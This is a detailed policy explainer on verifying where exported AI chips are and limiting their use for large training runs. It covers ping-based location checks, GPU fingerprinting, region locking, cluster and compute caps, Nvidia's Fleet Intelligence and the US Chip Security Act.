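| Machine in Sofia (Alpay and Alpay) | 30 | Tightest circle 3,168 km in radius |
| V100, an older Nvidia chip (Alpay and Alpay) | 167 | Within 270 km of its declared site |
| B200 (Alpay and Alpay) | 168 | Within 44 km of its declared site |
| European internet nodes (unsigned design paper) | 80 | Accurate to within about 100 km |
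| US internet nodes (unsigned design paper) | 450 | Accurate to within about 100 km |

The Tokyo and Sofia rows give hard limits based on the speed of light, while the other rows give the error in a best estimate. IAPS also cites an algorithm with a median error below 10 km where landmark coverage is excellent. For planning, 100 km seems a fair expectation where landmarks are dense, and several hundred where they aren't.

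Whether that is good enough depends on how near the border is. An error of 100 km hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur. But Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a check with that error couldn't show which of the two a chip was in.

### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres. But a GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals, so the owner of a smuggled chip can feed it false signals and make it report the wrong location. One research team built a working GPS spoofer for about $200, and another, at the University of Texas at Austin, steered an $80 million yacht off course without any sign of it on the instruments. Data centres also tend to block satellite signals, so each site would need antennas.

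Checking the chip's internet address or nearby Wi-Fi networks is no safer. IAPS cites a demonstration that faked such data for less than $120. Satellite positioning may still help near borders. Europe's Galileo system offers authenticated signals. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using them to supplement the timing checks where site owners agree to install antennas.

### From network tests to AI chips

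An H100 can already sign messages with its private key, so the method may need only new firmware and software. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. The demonstration used ordinary Google Cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Neither source gives the prototype's accuracy or states whether anyone tried to fool it. TechInformed reports that Nvidia has since developed optional software that uses the same principle.

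CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compared timed pings with alternatives including in-person and video inspections, asking owners to mail chips in, inventory software and GPS. It found that only timed pings and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what pings and inspections would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

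That is a good reason to prefer pings to routine inspections, as far as the model's assumptions hold. It doesn't show how much smuggling either would prevent, and CSET considers the deterrent effect unknowable. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method's significant shortcomings have had too little attention.

Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic. They rate the method as highly effective and minimally intrusive, and would use it as a continuous first check, with video or in-person inspections when something looks wrong. The two methods complement each other because they can catch different kinds of deception. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the men showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the right labels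 and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Asking the servers to sign a random number would have exposed the replicas, because they couldn't have responded. An inspector can notice that a building is too small for the chips that are supposed to be in it.

### What it would cost

Published estimates range from less than $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year. They describe networks of very different sizes. In 2024, IAPS assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing up to $3,000 to set up and up to $6,500 a year to run. Forty of them over three years would cost:

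40 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $900,000

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for the firmware. According to Transformer's account of the IAPS figures, that range is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. A few dozen landmarks may be enough to show that most chips are outside China. The larger network would provide the coverage needed near borders and in places with poor connections.

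Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy about 420 of them at $30,000 each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a regulator could save money by renting servers from cloud companies, or by concentrating landmarks around the countries where smuggling is most likely. But these estimates cover only firmware and servers, not the investigators who would have to follow up every suspicious reading. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

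### What the check depends on

Verifying a chip's location depends on keeping its private key secret. Somebody who extracted the key could put it in a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every challenge promptly while the real chip worked in Shanghai. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls key extraction the main security issue. Whether a state could do it is a question about attacks on hardware in general.

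The signing key must also stay in the same place as the computer that answers the landmark. Most GPUs can't run the exchange themselves, so in the anonymous design paper, the server's CPU handles the messages and passes them to the GPU for signing. If the CPU could sign them itself, or get signatures from a GPU in another country, the timing would locate the wrong machine.

A FlexHEG enclosure around the chip would make the key harder to steal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that this would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing such an enclosure would take one to two years, and that mass-producing it and retrofitting chips already in use would take another year.

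The location estimate also depends on honest data from the landmarks. In the B200 test, one of the 169 probes reported an impossibly fast reply because somebody had registered it in the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay spotted the error by comparing it with the others. Deliberate lies are harder to catch. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimate by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) to give correct locations even when a substantial share of the participants lie. Placing landmarks closer to a suspect site improves accuracy but also makes them easier for the suspect government to reach.

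Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run the landmarks. CSET prefers an independent organisation certified by BIS, since a manufacturer would be checking on its own customers.

The chip also needs a live connection, because the check measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. Licences, by contrast, can be delivered offline on a memory stick. The owner of a lawful cluster kept off the internet for security would have to open a connection for the checks or agree to physical inspections instead.

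Avellar and Grunewald note that the method doesn't work until the chips are installed and networked, so it would miss any diversion during shipping or storage. This gap is serious because smugglers often divert chips on the way to their declared destination. The regulator would notice only that the chips had never reported in, and only if it had a record of where each chip should be. CSET wants one body to track every chip's intended location, even after several resales.

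Avellar and Grunewald suggest another way to find chips that aren't online. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 GPUs), so removing a few more wouldn't disrupt them much.

### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, look for a way to avoid the danger of stolen keys. Their program fingerprints a GPU using the slight differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. It makes the GPU's many processing units race repeatedly to update a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which differs from chip to chip.

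The challenge is a number called a seed, which sets how long each unit waits before it joins the race. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner can't answer a new challenge with an old recording. The manufacturer would have to record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Recording enough for one new seed a day for five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip, at 2.9 seconds per run and the eight runs per seed used in Tee and Happel's test.

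Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the later check. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better of two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. If the true rate were 98.5%, a sweep of the 29,000 chips would misidentify about 435 of them. They also have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same after a chip is moved or restarted, or after its temperature changes.

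The running time is a bigger obstacle. A regulator would have to subtract it from the round-trip time, and a variation of just 1% in 2.9 seconds is 29 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.029 s ÷ 2 = 2,900 km

An uncertainty of 2,900 km is too large to distinguish Shanghai from Tokyo. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner could hide a chip's extra distance within this uncertainty, or gain time by making the program run faster. For now, the fingerprint is promising for identifying chips but not for locating them.

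Alpay and Alpay's system also combines a fingerprint with network timing. It told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but they were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. A regulator faced with 29,000 H100s would need to tell apart chips of the same model, which is harder.

### The critics' case

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking chips isn't feasible at scale and that owners could easily route the pings through proxy networks. Proxies can defeat a check based on internet addresses but not one based on timing, because sending a message through a proxy in Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shanghai and back adds delay. The objection works only if the proxy has the chip's key and can answer in its place.

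Hoefer also warns that a tracking system would create new security holes and reveal sensitive sites. Supporters reply that a timed message reveals only a rough location and nothing about the customer's data. Some owners may object even to that, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that the device measure its own distance from a landmark, perhaps without identifying itself, and certify only that it is in a permitted area. This would address much of the privacy concern, but it relies on the protected enclosure to stop the owner from tampering with the result.

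In March 2026, the trade association for Nvidia and other chipmakers called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. The published evidence supports "untested" more than "infeasible", and CSET recommends a trial period in which companies can try different methods before BIS requires any of them.

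Hoefer is more convincing when arguing that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for a firm with ties to China, and its replies would take the same time either way. The unsigned design paper acknowledges that its scheme can't detect someone who rents chips in a permitted country. The scheme also can't detect chips that China makes for itself. Location checks are therefore useful against smuggling but do little against a forbidden training run in a place where the chips are allowed.

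### Region locking

So far a failed check has only alerted the regulator. Region locking, as IAPS describes it, would also disable a chip when nobody can verify its location. IAPS compares it with printers that reject ink cartridges sold for another part of the world. The Chip Security Act doesn't require any such feature, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses in defending the bill.

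To enforce the rule itself, the chip would need a reliable clock to measure the time since it last passed a check, and such a clock is hard to protect from someone who controls the building. A digital licence would be simpler. The authoriser would renew a chip's licence only after the chip had passed a location check, and the meter from the licensing scheme would stop the chip when its licence ran out. With six-day licences, the 29,000 chips would stop within a week of arriving in Shanghai if their owner had no spare licences.

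False alarms then become much more expensive. If a check only reports, a wrong reading costs an investigator some time and the owner an explanation. If it controls the licence, a wrong reading can shut down a lawful business. Suppose each check wrongly fails 1% of lawful chips. For a cluster of 29,000, that is 290 chips a round, which could be enough to interrupt a job that needs all of them. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce this to almost nothing if the failures were independent:

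29,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 chips

Failed checks often wouldn't be independent. The chips in a data centre share the same lines to the outside world, so if a cable broke and traffic had to take a longer route, all 29,000 could fail together three times in a row. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an idle cluster of that size would lose about $1.4 million a day.

Longer licences give honest owners more time to resolve a bad reading, but they also give smugglers more time to train models. The unsigned design paper proposes comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip. It recommends against letting failed checks slow or disable chips until engineers have thoroughly validated the system. Chips would probably also need better protection against tampering, since owners have far more reason to attack a system that can disable their chips than one that only reports their location.

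IAPS also suggests a milder lock that would slow the links between chips until the owner explained the failed check. A training run spread over 29,000 chips would slow drastically, while work confined to one or two servers might hardly be affected.

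## Can a chip allow ordinary work but refuse large training runs?

IAPS suggested slowing the links between chips as a mild penalty for failing a location check. Chips could also be built with permanently slower links. These would be usage-limited chips, which work normally for permitted tasks but restrict those needed for large training runs. A hospital could use such chips to manage its records, and a company could use them to run a chatbot, without having to renew a licence. However, it is difficult to find a limit that restricts large training runs without affecting other work.

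### Fast links inside, slow links outside

The fixed set limits communication by giving each chip fast links to a group of pre-approved chips and only a slow link to everything else. BIS (2023) asked for comments on the idea when it tightened its export controls. In its example, up to 256 AI chips would recognise one another by their signatures and could exchange no more than 1 GB (a billion bytes) a second with the outside world, in at least one direction. BIS could exempt products with this limit from the controls. The exemption hasn't replaced the older approach, and BIS (2026) still sorted chips for China by processing performance and memory bandwidth.

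The limit would cripple training as developers usually do it. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 29,000-chip run would need 114 sets of 256. Suppose the model has 400 billion parameters and each step covers 16 million tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

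6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per step

3.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (29,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ≈ 3.3 seconds

At two bytes per parameter, the corrections total 800 GB and take 800 seconds to send at 1 GB/s. Every 3.3 seconds of work would be followed by a wait of more than 13 minutes, so the 100-day run would take about 67 years.

Jobs that fit within 256 chips would be unaffected. In 100 days, one set of 256 could perform about 9 × 10²³ training operations, less than a tenth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Lawful users with larger jobs would have to buy different chips. They include companies with permission to train frontier models and scientists whose simulations need fast links between thousands of chips.

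*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version in which an authority could approve new groups of chips after the sale. The owner declares which chips need to communicate. A small security processor beside each chip requests permission from the authority and receives the public keys of the approved partners. It then generates a random key for the chip's outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to those partners, so no other chip can read the data.

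They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would use about 3% of its computing power. They roughly estimate that owners would normally tolerate an extra 1–2% in cost, or 5% to satisfy a regulation. So companies might accept the encryption if a law required it, but probably wouldn't adopt it voluntarily.

### Training over slow links

The 67-year figure assumes that the sets exchange corrections after every step, but they don't have to. In a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each set trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sets merge their results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains the trade-off. Merging once every 50 steps cuts the traffic about fiftyfold, but the copies drift apart between merges, so longer gaps give a worse model.

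With a merge every 50 steps, the sets in the example would compute for 165 seconds and then communicate for 800, so the run would take about 585 days. Developers can also compress the corrections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the team that trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, compressed its corrections 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the machines spent 94.5% of their time computing. The same compression would cut the communication time in the example from 800 seconds to about 5.5, and the run would take 103 days. The fixed set would then delay the developer by three days, in addition to any loss of model quality.

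Rahman simulated much harsher conditions than the BIS example. The groups were no bigger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, which is the strictest limit in any published proposal. They communicated over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second, one-eightieth of the BIS limit. A run of 10²⁵ operations still cost only about three times as much as in a single data centre. Above that the method became much less efficient:

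| Size of run (operations) | Cost of hardware | Single-site run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120, and a single site could match the resulting model with about a fifth of the computation. Fast links therefore still matter for the largest runs, at least when the groups are this small. Part of the loss occurs because 16 chips hold too little memory for a large model, so the developer must train one that is too small for the budget. A BIS set would have 16 times as many chips, and Rahman expects costs to rise much more slowly with larger groups. The fixed set in the BIS example would therefore be a weaker barrier than the one Rahman's imaginary developer got past.

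These are simulations that extrapolate from smaller experiments, though Rahman says the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) provides evidence from real training on roughly a thousand chips. Its groups of chips don't wait for one another, and a central program merges the work of whichever groups have sent results. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

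Google's motive was reliability, because one broken chip in a tightly connected cluster can hold up all the others. The team simulated 1.2 million chips and found that a single cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for the same chips in eight independent groups. Lawful developers therefore have their own reasons to improve the technique, so a regulator couldn't treat loosely connected training as a sign of evasion. The technique would also make remote disablement less effective, because if an authoriser switched off one of the eight groups, the other seven would keep training.

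Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish one developer spreading a training run over several sites from a community pooling its machines, and warn that either would be harder to detect and shut down. They still see a role for export controls, since a developer has to acquire the chips however far apart they are.

If BIS lowered the limit to 100 megabits a second, an honest company would need almost 18 hours to load an 800 GB model onto its chips, compared with 13 minutes at 1 GB/s, and a patient developer could still reach 10²⁵ operations. Rahman instead proposes that governments register clusters by memory as well as computing power, and back this up with chip tracking, whistleblowers and forensic accounting. The fixed set looks useful for making a forbidden run more expensive, but on current evidence it wouldn't stop one.

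### Capping the total number of operations

A cap on operations would apply however the chips communicate. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof caps that halt the hardware at a set threshold. The simplest version would give each chip a lifetime allowance, but that doesn't work well. In the 29,000-chip run, each chip contributes:

10²⁶ ÷ 29,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

A lower allowance would stop the run, but a busy chip doing ordinary work would also use it up within 100 days. The developer could also get around the lower allowance by buying more chips and doing less of the run on each. The limit therefore has to apply to the total computation used to train a model, rather than to the computation done on each chip.

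Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this, using a processor that sits on each chip's data path:

1. The owner switches the chip off and on, which clears its memory, and the processor starts a count at zero.
2. The processor counts the chip's operations.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each had done.
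4. The receiving processor adds the new entries to its own log. If it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher number.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Say one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed on only totals, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 MB, which is small next to the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

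The obvious way to get around the cap is to save a half-trained model, restart the chips and load the model as if it were new data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that outside data either pass an audit or wait, perhaps for three months, before it can be loaded. A developer with a cap of 10²⁶ who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would then need ten restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could be loaded immediately, as long as the processor kept a running total of that data.

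This cap would allow any job below the threshold, on any number of chips. Honest developers would have to put up with audits or delays for their training data. They would probably also have to restart chips between jobs, because the count includes everything a chip has done since it was switched on. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improved, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel for this.

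### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

This counting scheme uses FlexHEG's enclosed rule-checker, which its designers call a guarantee processor. It would turn limits on clusters and operations into rules that can be updated. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can record, encrypt or block them. Engineers could add it to different makes of chip without trusting how each one works inside.

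The guarantee processor would have to keep up with the chip's data traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its memory, up to 900 GB with neighbouring chips and 128 GB with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the processor on the network connection, the slowest of the three, in place of the network card. That card already handles traffic between servers, and a company other than the chipmaker could supply it. Ansari says nobody has yet worked out how much performance an owner would lose by routing everything through a guarantee processor.

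To check more complicated rules, the processor needs information about what the chip is computing. Developers could declare each operation, and the processor could recalculate a random sample. Rechecking the work of one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 KB a second per chip, the 29,000 chips would produce about 25 terabytes of records a day, so the processors would have to summarise the records as they came in.

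A set number of parties, such as several governments, would have to sign each change to the rules. As another dead-man's switch, the processor could stop the chip if the owner went about three months without installing an update. That might worry buyers, since future rules could be much stricter. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests letting any owner return permanently to a basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. Low-communication training has made this riskier than it was in 2024, because an owner could switch to the basic rule and then train across many small clusters.

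FlexHEG's designers acknowledge several limits. David Dalrymple originally proposed a chip that enforced agreed rules entirely by itself, so that no authority had to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, says this is probably infeasible for early versions. They may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules, and they would need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. Some people will always find chips without the device, so FlexHEG could govern only the largest-scale AI development. A chip also can't detect intent. For example, searching software for flaws looks the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them.

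The hardware is at an early stage. In 2024 the team was working on a proof of concept that would cost less than $5,000 per unit and would not meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker, but an owner might be able to disconnect it more easily.

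### Telling training from inference

A much simpler rule would allow inference, which means running a finished model, and refuse training. Training alternates between computing and communicating in a distinctive pattern that software can learn to recognise. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using data such as power use and network traffic. Nobody in those settings was trying to disguise their work, and in April 2026 Ansari found no systematic tests of classifiers against people who were.

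Researchers have since begun to run such tests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on undisguised work across nine GPU models. The researchers then invented disguises and improved the classifier over several rounds, and rated the final version resistant to the disguises they had tried. That is encouraging, but a state could invent other disguises. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner who doesn't mind getting caught can keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier passes it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) sets a harder test by training its classifier on all but one type of disguise and then testing it on the one left out.

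False alarms would hurt honest users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its classifiers on five loads that weren't training, and they labelled all five as training. One was ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular bursts, and another was an oscillating power controller. Both produced the same kind of regular rise and fall in power use. A wrongly flagged company might have to reveal confidential work to clear itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest it could instead reproduce the error on a harmless job.

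Reinforcement learning makes the distinction itself less useful. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is inference. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from a token takes about six. If the developer learns from one attempt in ten, then for every token learned from:

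10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter on inference

1 × 6 = 6 operations per parameter on learning

About 77% of the computation is then inference, which can run on separate chips that do nothing else. A classifier monitoring only those chips would correctly report inference, even though the chips were helping to train a model.

The fixed set is also weaker against reinforcement learning, which Rahman notes is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Chips that make the attempts have to receive the updated model, but they send back only text. BIS suggested that limiting data in one direction might be enough. That holds for pretraining, because every set has to both send and receive corrections, but a limit only on outgoing data would hardly affect chips that send text.

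The FlexHEG count works better because it doesn't depend on the distinction. Each attempt would reach the learning chips with a log of the operations used to produce it, and those operations would count towards the cap. But a developer could let the attempts leave the system as ordinary chatbot output, strip off the logs and bring the text back as outside data. A billion words of English take up only about 6 GB, so an allowance for unexplained data small enough to prevent this would also hinder a company that wanted to retrain its chatbot on last week's customer conversations.

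## What do chipmakers and governments require today?

US export rules control who may buy advanced AI chips and where sellers may ship them. As of December 2026, they don't require a chip to prove its location, stay out of large clusters or stop working when a digital licence runs out. Nvidia has said it will make some foreign customers use a location-checking tool, and Congress is considering a law on location checking, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. Under either measure, a regulator might learn that chips had gone missing, but the chips would keep working.

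### The export rules in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased sales of certain chips to China and Macau in January. BIS used to presume that it would refuse an export licence, but it now considers each case. One condition in the Federal Register is that a product's total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to US customers. If a chip sold a million units in the United States, BIS could license up to 500,000 for China and Macau, about as many as CSET estimates smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that people who aren't allowed the chips can't use them remotely.

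On 31 May, BIS issued guidance on who needs a licence. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. But the guidance does not, "until further notice from BIS", require data centres that might already have unlicensed chips to stop using them. A lock that disabled those chips would go further than the guidance requires.

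Chinese developers can also rent chips in another country without importing any. BIS issued remote-access rules in November 2026 to close this gap. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The company in the earlier example, which bought 29,000 H100s for a supposed cloud business in Malaysia, would now need a licence first. If BIS approved the sale, officials would still need a way to find out if the chips left Malaysia.

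The rules also affect honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the US server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supports extra safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region". Nvidia says it will apply the new rules worldwide and wants Congress to write them into law.

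### How much smuggling is there?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled into China in 2024. At $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, that is enough for nearly five training runs of 29,000 chips each. CSET's figure of more than 450,000 chips covers 2024 and 2025 together. If both estimates are right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025. But the researchers may have counted differently, so the difference is weak evidence of growth.

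Criminal cases show how smugglers work, but not how many chips get through. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the accused fooled inspectors with replica servers. US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China, according to Martin and to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Investigators have to follow chips through several companies and countries. Transformer describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained" and says the agency has found it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling.

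### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers with GPUs in several data centres. According to Martin, it maps a customer's GPUs around the world, monitors their condition and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. It is free and open source. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away a chip can be, as in the timing tests described earlier.

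At first, customers could choose whether to use the tool. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. These customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia staff will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

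Nvidia hasn't said what share of its chips this is, but it is probably small. Epoch AI estimated that the major chipmakers had together sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even if each GPU covered by the tool did the work of three H100s, they would make up only:

100,000 × 3 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1.5%

The share of Nvidia's own chips would be somewhat higher, since the 20 million includes other companies' products.

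Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive the data outside audits. Its announcement is therefore a promise about future sales, and it is too early to judge how strictly Nvidia will keep it.

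Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The limit seems to be in the product rather than in the older chips, because engineers have already run a rudimentary location check on H100s. Unless Nvidia extends the tool, it would not cover the 29,000 H100s in the example or most of the chips smuggled in 2024.

The requirement also depends on the buyer's business. A foreign company that rents out GPUs has to use the tool, but the announcement doesn't mention companies that buy GPUs for their own research, so a smuggler could pose as one. Because customers run the tool themselves, stolen chips would appear as a gap in the records, and someone would have to compare those records with Nvidia's sales to notice it.

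Nvidia has strong leverage over any customer that expects to buy again. Rudometkin said his company would install Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. As with Petrie's firmware update, the incentive is weaker for anyone who already has enough chips for an unauthorized training run.

Location tracking by a chipmaker isn't entirely new. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats a report from two sources that Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a similar system to protect its in-house AI chips from theft. Alphabet has an easier job because it is tracking chips in its own data centres, where nobody is supposed to want the system to fail.

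### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The Act began as a more ambitious idea. In spring 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters about a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and rules for stopping them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. The startup rules would have been a form of remote disablement.

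The bill that Foster and seven other House members introduced on 15 May 2025 was narrower. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require chipmakers to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its sponsors then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a republished news report, said that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to countries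 such as China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Within two days, China had denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved one by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November the Chip Security Act was still under negotiation, and a final text was expected in December.

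The Act then gained the support of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December, he backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". His support improves the Act's chances, but the Act remains a proposal.

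On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing. In Hendrix's transcript, Scott opens by citing reports that companies were diverting American chips to Chinese-owned firms and, separately, that Chinese developers were using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He then asks whether chip companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

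Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that other lawmakers made similar accusations. In Nvidia's announcement three days earlier, Huang had said that the company was expanding its safeguards and would work with Congress. The announcement also expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to limit which chips, and how many, companies could export to "countries of concern".

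The Chip Security Act mostly addresses diversion. Location checks can't detect remote rental, which is the target of the November export rules.

### What the Act would require

Congress has changed the Act a good deal since 2025. The table compares the original bill, archived in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), with the version that Huizenga, one of its House sponsors, offered for the defence bill on 28 June 2026 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

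| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion, chosen from several methods |
| What the Commerce Department must study next | Tamper protection, workload checks and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function | Tamper protection and other ways to prevent unauthorised use |
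| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
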